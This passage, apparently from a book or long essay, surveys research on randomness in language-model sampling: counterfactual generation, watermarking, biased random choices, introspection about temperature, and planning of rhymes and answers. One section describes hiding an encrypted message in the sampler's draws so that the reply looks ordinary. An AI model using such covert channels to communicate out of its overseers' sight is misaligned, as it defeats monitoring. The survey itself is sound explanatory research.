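Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built a sampler that can be used to answer such questions about its past output. It saves the state of the random generator before each draw, which takes far less memory than saving a noise value for every token in the vocabulary. Later it can regenerate the same noise and apply it to new scores. Restarting from the original seed would not be enough because if, for example, the first twenty tokens of the old reply are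 now part of the input, the generator would give the twenty-first token the noise that belonged to the first.

They asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, for a fantasy story about a captain. It wrote about Captain Lyra, who finds the Golden Isle, touches its treasure, and sails away having lost everyone she loved. They changed the name to Maeve in the opening sentence and generated the rest again. With fresh noise, the story soon diverged from the original and introduced a sea goddess and a carved box. With the original noise, it followed the old wording until the discovery of the island, but then ended happily, with Maeve wishing for her lost love to return and getting her wish. One story is weak evidence, but the team also altered a random token in replies to 2,000 questions from real users, twice for each reply. In both models they tried, reusing the original noise kept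 the rest of the reply closer to the original than fresh noise did.

The method can also reveal biases that don't show up in averages. The team had Llama invent census records and kept 114 fictional people. The men and the women had the same median income. The team then changed each person's sex and generated the records again with the same random numbers. For most of the men, income stayed the same or fell after the change, and for most of the women, it stayed the same or rose.

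Part of this finding depends on the choice of sampler. Researchers can estimate the average effect of changing "male" to "female" with fresh noise, if they draw often enough. But a statement about what most individuals would have earned depends on which alternative each record is paired with, and a dart could have paired them differently. Ravfogel and colleagues compare their work with this experiment and report that the Gumbel sampler produced alternatives closer to the originals than the dart did.

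Ravfogel and colleagues deal with texts whose noise nobody saved, so their algorithm works backwards from a word to noise that could have produced it. If the word in the lunch example is "bread", the algorithm first draws its winning total, say 2.50. This total comes from a Gumbel distribution located at the logarithm of 11.11, or 2.41, which is the same whichever word wins. The algorithm then draws totals for "soup" and "fish" from their own distributions, accepting only values below 2.50, say 1.81 and 0.37. Subtracting the scores leaves noise of −0.19 for "soup", 1.50 for "bread" and 0.37 for "fish". This is a random pick from all the noise that would have led to "bread", weighted by how likely each set of values was, and it need not be the noise that occurred.

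They used the method to check how cleanly researchers can edit a model. They moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome in GPT2-XL, an older model, using MEMIT, a technique that changes a few weights to alter a single fact. To see how much the edit affected other texts, they generated 500 continuations of Wikipedia sentences with the original model, recovered the noise and replayed it through the edited one. Typically 10% to 15% of the text changed, the smallest disturbance of any technique they tried. On 75 texts about the Louvre, the edit worked only 54.6% of the time, and the rest still put the museum in Paris. Other details also changed. In one text, the museum's founding went from 1308, under Bernard le Gendre, to 1108, under Pope Hadrian. With fresh noise, they could not have distinguished such side effects from the ordinary variation between two draws.

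*Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the idea to pupils' writing. It recovers the noise from an existing piece, changes the target score in the prompt, and generates the text again with the same noise. The result is a better or worse version that still resembles the original.

All of these methods assume that the noise works in the Gumbel way. Ravfogel and colleagues defend this assumption by showing that it follows from Thurstone's model of choice, but they describe the appeal to Thurstone as mostly an appeal to precedent. Counterfactual stability doesn't single out the Gumbel method either. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) constructs alternatives, one of which uses a grid of noise values instead of one value per outcome. On a real server, though, the code determines what the same random numbers would have produced, so if it uses a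 dart, the dart's answer is the true one, even if it seems odd.

### A message in the dart

The first section compared the random number to a dart that contains no knowledge of language, but the number can contain other information. Some companies that sell language models watermark the text with a hidden statistical pattern so that they can recognise it later. One way to create this pattern is to control the random draws.

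The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, proposed a scheme of this kind in 2022. The sampler uses a secret key and the last few tokens of the text to compute a number between 0 and 1 for each candidate token, then runs the Gumbel race with these numbers. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, and each token comes up as often as it should under the network's probabilities.

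Someone with the key can recompute the numbers for any text and check whether those of the chosen words are suspiciously high. In ordinary text, the numbers average 0.5. In watermarked text, the number for a chosen word with probability p averages 1 / (1 + p), because an unlikely word needs a high number to be chosen. In the lunch example, this is 0.60 for "soup", 0.80 for "bread" and 0.92 for "fish", or 0.68 overall. After a hundred words chosen from similar probabilities, the average would be about six standard deviations above that of ordinary text. When the network gives the next word a probability of 1, the average is 0.5, as in ordinary text, so that word provides no evidence of a watermark.

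The draws can also carry a longer message. A well-encrypted message looks like a string of random digits, so a sender could feed one to the sampler in place of random numbers. The result would read like any other reply to the prompt. A recipient with the same network, prompt and key could work out which digits led to those words and decrypt them, as long as both computers rounded their sums the same way. The text would then contain a message that is not in the weights or the scores.

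Such a hidden message is hard to reconcile with the view that all the meaning in a reply comes from the network and the draw adds only accident. It also shows that "random" is relative to the reader, since someone with the key can read a message in numbers that are independent noise to an ordinary reader. Still, the message can only be encoded in the choices that the network's probabilities leave open, and it contributes nothing to what the reply tells an ordinary reader about lunch.

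### Chance before the first word

The samplers described so far all add randomness after the network has computed its scores. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, tried adding it beforehand, for tasks where several random choices have to fit together. Someone who writes the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear?" must already have thought of the answer, "sneakers", although it comes last. A system that draws one token at a time has to pick "shoes" from a distribution that averages over all the riddles it could go on to write.

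They reduced such tasks to toy problems. In one, each training example listed two children and then their shared parent, from a large hidden family tree, and the trained model had to produce new trios of the same kind. In another, it had to find triangles in a web of connections. In the last two, it had to produce a jumbled list of links that would form a circle or a line when rearranged. The score was the share of outputs that were valid, absent from the training examples and not duplicates of one another.

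During training, the team put an unrelated string of random characters in front of each example. To generate something new, they supplied a new random string and used greedy decoding. Greedy decoding gives only one output per prompt, but changing the string produced many different valid outputs, and longer strings produced more. Without the strings, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters scored almost zero even with random sampling at the output, because it kept producing the same few results.

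Nagarajan and colleagues write that they do not understand why meaningless strings help, but they offer two conjectures. A random string at the start may let the network work out one idea at a time, where it would otherwise have to work out many at once and average over their next words. It may also help the network make several linked choices together instead of one by one. On two of the four problems, however, the small GPT-2 model did better with the strings than with ordinary sampling only because a top-k cut was restricting the ordinary sampling. The method also needs special training, and the team leaves open whether it would help with realistic text.

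#### Random variables inside the network

In this method, the random string is still outside the network, in the text it receives. *The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) moves the random input inside the network. *Meta's Free Transformer introduces a new approach to LLM decision-making* (The Decoder) explains the motive with Fleuret's example of a program that writes film reviews. In an ordinary model, nothing determines at the start whether a review will be positive. That depends on the words the sampler draws, and at every step the network has to infer the review's direction from the words so far.

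Fleuret's design adds random variables in the middle layers. During training, an extra component reads the whole text and sets these variables to values that help the rest of the network predict it. A limit on how much information the variables can carry prevents the component from passing on the text itself. It may learn, without explicit instruction, to pass on something like "negative review". When the system generates text, there is no finished text to read, so the variables take random values, which the later layers use to set the direction of the reply. The extra component adds about 3% to the computation. Performance improved most in programming and mathematics, by roughly 3% to 11% on harder tasks.

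*Latent Thought Models with Variational Bayes Inference-Time Computation* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a related design in which "latent thought vectors" guide the sampling of every token. Training quickly fits a separate set of these vectors to each text and slowly adjusts the weights that all texts share.

In the Free Transformer, the same text and weights can lead to different scores, depending on the internal random variables, so the usual summary that the network is deterministic and only the sampler is random doesn't apply. Both designs also draw tokens at the end, so chance enters twice. Nobody could detect the difference from the texts alone, because for any system with hidden random variables, there is an ordinary next-token distribution that produces each text with the same probability. It is found by averaging the system's next-token probabilities over the possible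 values of the hidden variables, weighted by how likely each value is given the text so far. Where the noise enters therefore doesn't restrict which texts can appear or how often, but it does affect how hard the function is to learn and compute, which is presumably why Fleuret's results improved.

### Reasoning without a draw

A system can also do without the random draw, at least while it works towards an answer. In the ordinary loop, the sampler picks a word, such as "soup", and the network's next input includes the vector for that word. In "soft" reasoning, the next input is a blend of the vectors for the possible words, weighted by their probabilities, such as 0.67 times the vector for "soup" plus 0.24 times the vector for "bread" plus 0.09 times the vector for "fish".

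Researchers at Meta tried a more radical version, called Coconut, in 2024. It feeds the network's final vector straight back in as the next input, without going through the vocabulary. In their tests it did better than written-out reasoning on logic puzzles that require a search through many paths, but worse on school mathematics.

Apart from rounding differences, such reasoning runs the same way every time. A common way to improve accuracy is to draw several separate chains of reasoning and take the most frequent answer, but this doesn't help when the chains are identical. Some researchers have therefore restored randomness by adding noise, in some cases Gumbel noise, to the blended vectors. The reply itself still has to be in words, so when the reasoning ends, the system goes back to choosing one token at a time.

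## Whether a model can control its own randomness

In most writing, the exact odds of each word don't matter as long as the result reads well, but some tasks require particular odds. A quiz should have its correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and a program that simulates voters should give each answer as often as real voters do. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024), a study of simulated coin flips, points out that noise from the sampler is not enough for this. The network must also give each outcome the right probability.

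### The odds of words and the odds of actions

Suppose a language model steers a robot, and the best policy is to go left 70% of the time and right 30%. In a conventional game-playing system, the network outputs those two probabilities and a separate program draws an action from them. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) note in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that a language model assigns probabilities to tokens rather than to actions, and that "move left" and "move right" start with the same token.

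The probability of an action therefore depends on several draws. Suppose the network gives "move" a probability of 0.8 as the first word and "go" 0.2. It then gives "left" a probability of 0.75 after "move" and 0.5 after "go". The robot goes left with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70, as it should, although none of the next-token distributions contains 0.70. In general, the probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that express it.

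Reasoning makes it harder for a model to control how often it gives each answer. If the reasoning ends with "so I'll go left", the model assigns nearly all the probability to "left" when it answers. To go right 30% of the time, it would have to produce reasoning that ends in "right" in 30% of its runs, even though every run starts from the same instruction.

### Requests for random numbers

Gu and colleagues asked models from the Gemini and Qwen families for three kinds of random number: a digit from 0 to 9, a number between 0 and 1, and a number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). In the first two cases, every value was supposed to be equally likely. The researchers typically sent each request 1,024 times, in separate conversations.

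They then calculated a p-value, the probability that a perfect random generator would stray at least this far from the target. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a mismatch. For the digits, three of the four models in the main comparison had p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁰. The highest p-value in that comparison was about 2 × 10⁻⁴², for Gemini 3.0 Pro on the bell curve.

These biases were large, which a tiny p-value alone doesn't show, because with a thousand samples even a modest bias can produce one. The models favoured 7, 42 and numbers near the middle of the range. When Qwen3-8B had to pick a number from 1 to 100 without reasoning first, it answered 42 every time. Other biases came from the order of the options. Asked to choose evenly from "left, right, up, down, fire", models favoured "up". With "up" and "down" moved to the front, they favoured "left" and "right", which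 were now in or next to the middle of the list.

The team also read the probabilities of the ten digits directly, with reasoning switched off. They compared two reasoning models with their base models, the same networks before developers train them to follow instructions and reason.

| Network | Likeliest digit | Least likely digit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | under 0.01% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 14% | 5% |
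| OLMo3-7B-Think | 69% | 0.02% |
| OLMo3-7B, base | 14% | 6% |

The base models were far from perfect, but much closer to the 10% that each digit should have had.

Changing the sampler's settings didn't solve the problem. Across a wide range of temperatures and top-p and top-k cuts, the highest p-value for the bell curve was 7 × 10⁻⁸. The softmax formula shows why temperature is a poor remedy. OLMo3-7B-Think's most likely digit is about 3,500 times as likely as its least likely one. A temperature of 2 reduces this ratio to its square root, about 60, and even at 10 the most likely digit would still be more than twice as likely as the least likely one. No temperature can make a lower-scoring digit more likely than a higher-scoring one. Above a temperature of 2, many replies no longer contained a readable number.

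Showing a model its earlier picks made its digit counts more even. Gemini 2.5 Pro then used all ten digits about equally often, but it tended to avoid the ones it had just picked, so its next pick was partly predictable. When it had to write all 1,024 digits in a single reply, the same pattern could recur every ten digits.

### The patrol task

Predictable choices can be costly when someone else is trying to anticipate them. Gu and colleagues told models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers, A, B, C or D. The prompt explained that an attacker would adapt to the patrol's habits and that each server should therefore have an equal chance of inspection. The attacker watches for a while and then attacks the server that the patrol inspects least often, so the attack succeeds with probability

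1 − min(p_A, p_B, p_C, p_D)

where p_A is the share of inspections that go to server A, and so on. The best the patrol can do is to give each server 25%, which lets the attacker succeed 75% of the time. Over 1,024 separate calls, the choices of three recent Gemini models would have let the attacker succeed between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected C on 70% of calls and B on 30%. It inspected D about once in a thousand calls.

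The prompt stated the correct policy, including the odds, so the models only had to carry it out.

### Newer models and uneven odds

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) repeated this kind of test in November with newer models and mostly uneven odds. A typical prompt told the model to choose J with probability 1/4 and F with probability 3/4. After reasoning, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the more likely letter in all 960 replies with uneven odds, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6. People given such odds tend to match their choices to the probabilities instead.

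Across nine targets from 1% to 99%, the three models' choices were off by 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points on average. A program that always chose the more likely letter, and split its choices evenly when the odds were equal, would be off by 15.4 points. Reasoning roughly doubled the error of Qwen3.8 27B, an open-weight model, from 9.1 points when it answered at once to 18.4.

One explanation is that the more likely letter looks like the right answer when the question is which letter to choose. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) adds that a single random pick has no correct answer. Either J or F is acceptable in any one reply, and the error appears only over many replies, so training that grades each reply separately would have nothing to correct.

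Foster also let models see their earlier choices in a series of ten, and some began adjusting their choices to match the target proportion. With a target of 1/3, Gemma 4 31B chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 series. Random choices would have produced exactly three in about 12 series.

### Is the fault in the scores or in the draw?

*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of random processes. Its 448 problems include named distributions, short programs with random output, lists to shuffle and everyday scenarios. In one problem, six components have different chances of failure, and the model must give a possible number of failures in one inspection. A model answers each problem 100 times at temperature 1, and a statistical test compares the answers with 10,000 true samples. The test is lenient, since a model fails a problem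 only if the p-value is below 0.0001.

An ordinary random generator passes every problem. The best language model tested, Nemotron-3 Super 120B, passed 32.6%. GPT-5.4 passed 15.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 4.7%, both less than the very small Qwen3.5-2B, which passed 17.7%. With only two answers per problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 97.8%. Its individual answers were plausible, but together they were far too alike or had the wrong proportions.

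For a small Llama model, the team found that the answers closely matched the probabilities the network had computed for them, so the sampler was working correctly and the fault was already in the probabilities. Reasoning raised the pass rate of four models by between 0 and 3.5 percentage points. Raising the temperature helped more. Nemotron-3 Super's pass rate on the text and code problems rose from about 5% at a temperature of 0.1 to nearly 40% at 1.2. This is consistent with Gu and colleagues' finding that temperature did not eliminate the bias, because the model still failed more than half the problems at its best setting.

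The results also complicate the comparison between base models and their post-trained versions. *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* (Renda, Hopkins and Carbin, 2023) found that training a model to follow instructions made its random numbers worse. In three small models that Abaskohi and colleagues compared, such training usually made the answers less varied, but it raised the share of problems passed by 1 to 9 points. The base models sometimes gave impossible values, which counted against them. Gu and colleagues considered only the probabilities of the ten digits, so such mistakes could not affect their comparison. Post-training seems to make models better at staying within the possible answers but worse at spreading their choices among them.

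### Right proportions without random draws

A list can have the right proportions even if almost none of its entries are random. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Jia Gu, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked models for a list of several hundred numbers in which, for example, 2 should appear 70% of the time and 1, 3 and 4 should each appear 10% of the time. They compared the requested probabilities, the next-token probabilities at each step, and the proportions in the finished list.

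In "exploratory" models (E-models), such as GPT-4o and Mistral Small, the probabilities at each step were fairly close to the task's odds, though always more concentrated. In "deterministic" models (D-models), such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5, one number usually had a probability above 0.9, and the most likely number changed from step to step. The finished lists were about equally accurate, though D-models did somewhat worse on the 70% task and slightly better on a task with nearly even odds.

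An E-model's list roughly matches the target distribution because the sampler makes many draws with roughly the right probabilities. In a D-model, the draws have little effect on the list, and the network in effect writes out a sequence that looks random. Raising the temperature changed D-models' probabilities less than E-models'. The team found almost no correlation to support their suspicion that D-models kept a running count and raised the probability of any number that had appeared too rarely. They suggest instead that D-models follow some overall plan, which nobody has yet identified.

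Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, found similarly rigid behaviour at a temperature of 1.0. They gave a model the number of heads in 10 coin flips and asked it to predict the number in 100. A program then simulated 10 new flips of a coin with the predicted bias, gave the model the result, and repeated the process many times. Earlier researchers had used this method to infer a model's general beliefs about coins. If each prediction is a random draw that combines the evidence with a prior belief, the predictions settle into a pattern that reflects that belief, whatever the initial number of heads.

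GPT-4o mini instead predicted close to 70 heads in 100 flips after seeing 7 in 10, and close to 40 after seeing 4. A series of this kind drifts until all 10 flips come up the same, and then it stays there. A series that starts with 7 heads ends at all heads 70% of the time and at all tails 30% of the time. A researcher who assumed that the predictions were random draws would conclude that the model believes all coins are completely biased, when it had only repeated the proportion it was shown.

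Three other models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached the same pattern from every starting point, and so did all six models on a task about life expectancy. Cui and Yu classify this behaviour as random, but that inference is weak because a model that always predicted 50 heads, or a lifespan of 80, would also give the same results from every starting point. The method can still expose some fixed rules, like GPT-4o mini's.

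### Borrowed randomness

Models do much better when they are given a random number. Gu and colleagues put a number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asked for a random choice from seven colours. Given 0.639, Qwen3-32B multiplied it by 7, dropped the fraction to get 4, and counted from zero along the list to reach purple. With a fresh number in each prompt, Qwen models with 4 billion parameters or more chose digits evenly enough to pass the statistical test, and those with 8 billion or more also passed when asked to draw from a bell curve. The task no longer requires any randomness from the model, which only has to compute a fixed function of the prompt and the number, as in the equation Y = f(X, U) from the previous section.

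When the team asked models to invent the starting number, or seed, themselves, the earlier biases returned. Letting Gemini models write and run Python code initially didn't help, apparently because the software restarted the generator from the same seed each time. Results improved when the team prompted the models to take the seed from the clock, though Gemini 2.5 did not always do so.

Some of the models' reasoning described a random number generator that did not exist. A summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning mentioned an internal random number generator that had produced a 3, but the model then answered 8. The sampler does contain a real generator, but the network cannot call it or read its output. The network receives only the words the generator helped to choose.

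Foster gave his six models a working tool that returned random numbers. In the task with stated odds, they used it almost every time. Their average error fell from 15–19 points to 1–3 points, about what chance alone would produce in samples of that size. In a game where the models had to work out the best odds themselves, several often did not use it.

#### Rejection sampling in words

Xiao and colleagues used outside randomness in a less direct way. In rejection sampling, a standard statistical method, one process proposes values and another accepts or rejects them so that the accepted values have the desired odds. The chance of accepting a proposed value x is

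A(x) = P(x) / (M × Q(x))

where P is the desired probability, Q is the probability of proposing the value, and M is the largest ratio of P to Q. Suppose the target is a 1 with a probability of 0.3 and a 0 otherwise, and the proposals come from a fair coin. The ratios are 0.6 and 1.4, so M is 1.4. The method accepts every 0 and 43% of the 1s. Out of 100 proposals, about 50 zeros and 21 ones survive, and 21 out of 71 is 30%.

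The team described this procedure in a prompt, had an ordinary program flip the coin, and asked the model only whether to accept each result. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average error over 101 targets fell from about 20 percentage points to 6. In most of their tests on four models, the error fell by more than half.

This is surprising at first, because accepting 43% of the 1s is itself a random choice of the kind that models make badly. But the 0s need no random choice, so an error in how often the model accepts 1s has a smaller effect on their final share. If the model accepted 55% of the 1s, their final share would be about 35%, so an error of 12 percentage points in the acceptance rate would cause an error of only 5 or 6 points in the result.

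The wording of the prompt also helped, for reasons that remain unclear. When the team always proposed a 1, which removed the outside randomness, the error still fell to about 12 points. The model usually left M out of its calculation, and when the team instructed it to include M, the error rose again to about 18 points. Even at its best, the method is only a partial remedy, because every proposal needs a new coin flip from outside the model.

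The same Llama model was good at judging whether a set of 100 flips had come from a coin with a stated bias, and it identified its own flips as not matching that bias. So neither ignorance of the odds nor a faulty sampler explains these failures. Because the sampler follows the network's scores, the network shapes the odds of every answer. But it does not reliably make them match the odds given in the instructions or in the model's own reasoning, such as a 70% chance of "left".

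### Can a model tell its own temperature?

A model that could detect how random its draws were might be able to adjust for it. But the sampler applies the temperature only after the network has computed its scores, so the temperature can affect the network only through the words already drawn.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, tried to get Gemini 1.0 Pro to report its sampling temperature. When they asked directly, it usually answered that it had none, and it sometimes answered as if the question were about body heat. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and to judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love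 hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high".

Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal form of introspection. They call a report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. Here the temperature affected the sentence, and the sentence led to the answer. They contrast this with a case where Gemini wrote a poem and claimed to have read it aloud several times, evidently imitating how people describe writing. They accept that the model only inferred its temperature from its own words, but point out that on some philosophical accounts people also learn about their own minds by interpreting their own behaviour. They used their examples to illustrate a concept and did not measure how often the model was right.

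In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that anyone could make the same inference. They compare the model to a person whose temperature is taken while they sleep and who is shown the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly say that they have a fever, but they didn't learn this by introspection. For a model to count as introspecting, they require that it learn about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same computation or less.

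They also tested the reports, using four GPT and Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2. Some prompts asked for a "factual" sentence and others for a "crazy" one. The models nearly always reported a low temperature after a factual sentence and a high one after a crazy sentence, whatever the real setting. In a further test, models judged the temperature used for their own sentences no better than that used for other models' sentences, and no better than chance. This counts against the looser definition as well, at least for these models, because a report that is right only by chance is little evidence that the temperature influenced it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) cites these results to support a similarly strict standard.

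A network could in principle judge its sampling temperature better than an outsider could. It computed the probabilities for every word it wrote, so it could detect whether the sampler had kept choosing the network's top-ranked words, as happens at low temperatures, or had often chosen unlikely ones. Another model would lack this evidence because its probabilities would be different. But an identical copy of the network would have it too, and Song and colleagues found no advantage even when a model judged sentences it had written itself.

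Researchers can test more cleanly whether a model can report states inside its network. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes changing a model's internal activity without changing the visible text, and asking about the change before the model has written anything, so a correct report cannot come from reading the text. Temperature cannot be tested this way because it has no effect until the sampler draws the first token. On services that fix the temperature at 1.0, a model could also report the temperature correctly because it had learned the documentation.

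### Letting a model set its own temperature

A model can change its temperature without being able to sense it. Parhar (2025), in *Getting an LLM to Set Its Own Temperature*, built a small system in which Qwen2.5-7B can call a tool that changes the sampler's temperature partway through a reply. Parhar tested it by asking for the answer to a sum and then for an abstract poem containing the answer. The model could set a low temperature for the arithmetic and a higher one for the poem. Parhar calls the technique ThermoAsk and presents it as a demonstration, without measuring whether it improves the replies.

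Parhar started with the problem of picking a random whole number from 1 to 20. At an infinite temperature, all 20 numbers would be equally likely, but so would every other token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, only one draw in 2,500 would be a number from 1 to 20, so this method works only if the sampler first excludes all other tokens, as Parhar's chart does. It also produces only equal odds, so a model would still need the right gap between its scores for left and right to go left 70% of the time.

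ThermoAsk gives a model some control over its randomness, but that control depends on the whole system. The network cannot change the sampler directly. It can only make certain words likely, including those that request a new temperature, and the sampler draws that request at the old temperature.

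## When an answer is settled: before, at or after the draw

A random draw doesn't always affect the answer. When someone asks for the capital of France, the sampler may pick "The" or "It" as the first word, and the reply will name Paris either way. In other cases, the draw of a single word determines the final answer. Sometimes only later text settles what an earlier word was about, or whether the model "meant" it.

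Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, found a way to tell some of these cases apart. They stop a text at a given word, have the model finish it many times, and count the final answers. One of their illustrations is the question of who the British head of state is. Suppose that the model starts by stating the year, and that the network gives "2021" a probability of 0.6 and "2024" a probability of 0.4. Suppose also that 95% of the continuations from "2021" end with Queen Elizabeth, compared with 5% of those from "2024". Before the draw, the chance that the answer will be Queen Elizabeth is

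0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59

After the year is drawn, the probability that the continuation ends with Queen Elizabeth is either 0.95 or 0.05, so this one draw nearly settles the answer. If the probability had been 0.95 whichever year was drawn, the answer would have been nearly settled before the draw.

The same arithmetic limits how often draws can lower a likely answer's chance to 50% or less. Suppose 99% of runs from a prompt end in the same answer. At least half of the runs that reach a point where that answer's chance is 50% or less will end differently. Since only 1% of all runs end differently, at most 2% can reach such a point.

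### Rhymes planned before the line

Rhyming verse is a good place to look for answers that exist before the draw, because the rhyme comes last and the words leading up to it have to fit. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found patterns in the network's activity that corresponded to "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line had begun.

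They then suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", and the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The earlier words changed too, since "like a" was only useful for leading up to "rabbit". The team could also plant a word that didn't rhyme, such as "green", and get a line that ended with it. In a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the planted word 70% of the time.

The line break was part of the prompt, so the network had computed these candidates before the sampler drew anything. But there were at least two, so the network had narrowed down the ending without fixing it. The team found such patterns in only about half of the poems it examined. Its method may have missed some plans, or the model may not always plan.

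Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, point out that this evidence was a few persuasive examples from one closed model, obtained with a resource-intensive method that outsiders could not repeat. They used a simpler method on 23 open-weight models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. To turn a rhyme on "-ing" into one on "-ight", they averaged the network's activity at the end of many first lines for each rhyme, then subtracted the "-ing" average from the "-ight" average. They added one and a half times this difference to the network's activity at a single position, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and let the model run normally from there.

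Most models then used the new rhyme in the second line about as often as they normally used the original one. The exceptions were the models that could barely rhyme to begin with. In one couplet, Gemma 2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the change, it followed the same line with "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Successful steering shows that the network's activity at the end of the first line influences the rhyme, but not that the words in between lead up to it. Maar and colleagues tested this separately. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the same model supply the missing word. In every model, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance, although nothing in the prompt now called for a rhyme. The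 models had evidently written the middle of the line to suit a particular kind of ending.

The same pattern appeared in short answers to questions, where the article "a" or "an" comes before the noun. Steering the model at the question mark towards a noun such as "elephant" affected both the article and the noun.

In the rhyme experiment, the sampler drew words at random, 50 times for each first line. The draws varied the wording, but the network's activity at one earlier position still strongly influenced the rhyme. Such planning covers perhaps ten words, but Maar and colleagues suggest that it can also extend over a whole chain of reasoning. They cite earlier experiments in which a prompt nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models then wrote reasoning that justified it. The wrong answer must have influenced the reasoning before the answer appeared in the text.

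### Single words that change the answer

In other texts, the answer stays open until a particular word appears. Bigelow and colleagues looked for such words, which they call forking tokens, in the output of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. For each question, they first produced one answer by greedy decoding. At every position in that answer, they tried up to ten alternative tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%, and had the model finish the text 30 times from each one. A second model extracted the final answers. This took about a million tokens per question, so they used only roughly 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

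A statistical model then looked for sudden jumps in the odds of the final answers as the text progressed.

| Task | Texts with at least one sudden jump |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% |
| Multiple-choice mathematics problems | 30% |
| School mathematics with free answers | 27% |
| Stories with a choice of two endings | 7% |
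| Keeping track of a coin | 0% |

In most of the texts without a jump, the model was confident of a single answer from start to finish, so these answers too were settled before the first draw. Texts without a jump were the majority on six of the seven tasks.

One text with a jump answered a question about an American actress. At first the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At the 34th token, the text falsely named Mia Sara as the actress born on a certain date, and from then on nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. Someone who checked the model's confidence only at the end would have found it close to 100%, although it had been about 40% at the start.

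In a physics question, the model's equation came to 8.9, the correct answer, but the next sentence gave the result as 9.8. For the first digit of that result, the network had given "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29%. Greedy decoding therefore always produces the wrong answer here, while a random draw at temperature 1 would have picked the correct first digit 29% of the time.

Some forks came at words or punctuation that looked unimportant. In a mathematics problem about electricity use, the most likely final answer switched between $3,528 and $504 depending on whether the text had an opening bracket at one point. Both were wrong. The correct answer, 21, had been the most likely at the start but no longer was by that point.

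Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how often a draw would take the text away from the greedy answer to a point where the odds of the possible answers were very different. With two possible answers, a shift from 50–50 to about 92–8 was just large enough to count. Small risks build up quickly over a long text, and the average chance of finishing the text without such a departure was between 13% and 33%, depending on the task.

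The 67% to 87% estimate follows the greedy text from beginning to end and counts the risk of a harmful departure at each token. An ordinary run would usually leave that text early through a harmless change of wording and then face different risks, so the estimate is not the share of ordinary runs that end in a different answer. On the coin task, the chance of getting through the greedy text without a harmful departure was only 20%, even though none of the texts had a sudden jump. The odds of each final answer, measured at the start of the text, are a better guide to how much the draws matter.

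Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people usually have some idea of what they are going to say, while language models "truly decide what to say next on the fly". Someone who means to say that Billy woke up in a hotel, but says "hole" by mistake, will correct the slip. A language model might continue with a story about a hole. The rhyme experiments show that this overstates the difference, since even small models prepare for words they have not yet written. A network can prepare a rhyme in one forward pass, but the answer to a mathematics problem may depend on steps the network has not yet carried out, so there may be no answer to plan for until those steps are in the text.

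### Twenty questions

A draw can also settle something that, according to the model's output, was settled long before. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) uses the game of twenty questions as an example. A user tells a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and gives up. The chatbot then names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits.

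A person who had thought of an object at the start could not do this honestly. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the chatbot never picked one. Each reply only had to be consistent with the earlier ones, and each narrowed the set of objects that could still become the answer. They describe the remaining objects as "in superposition", meaning a distribution over possibilities, and explicitly avoid claiming that the network contains a representation of all of them.

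Suppose the chatbot has said that the object is alive and bigger than a person. Those replies were about a horse if the last draw produces "horse", and about an oak tree if it produces "oak tree". Before that draw, only the odds favour one reading over the other, so the later draw determines what the earlier words referred to.

Even then, the object is settled only for that run. Sampling commits the conversation to one branch of a tree, but a user can always go back to an earlier point and explore another (Shanahan, 2024, *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*).

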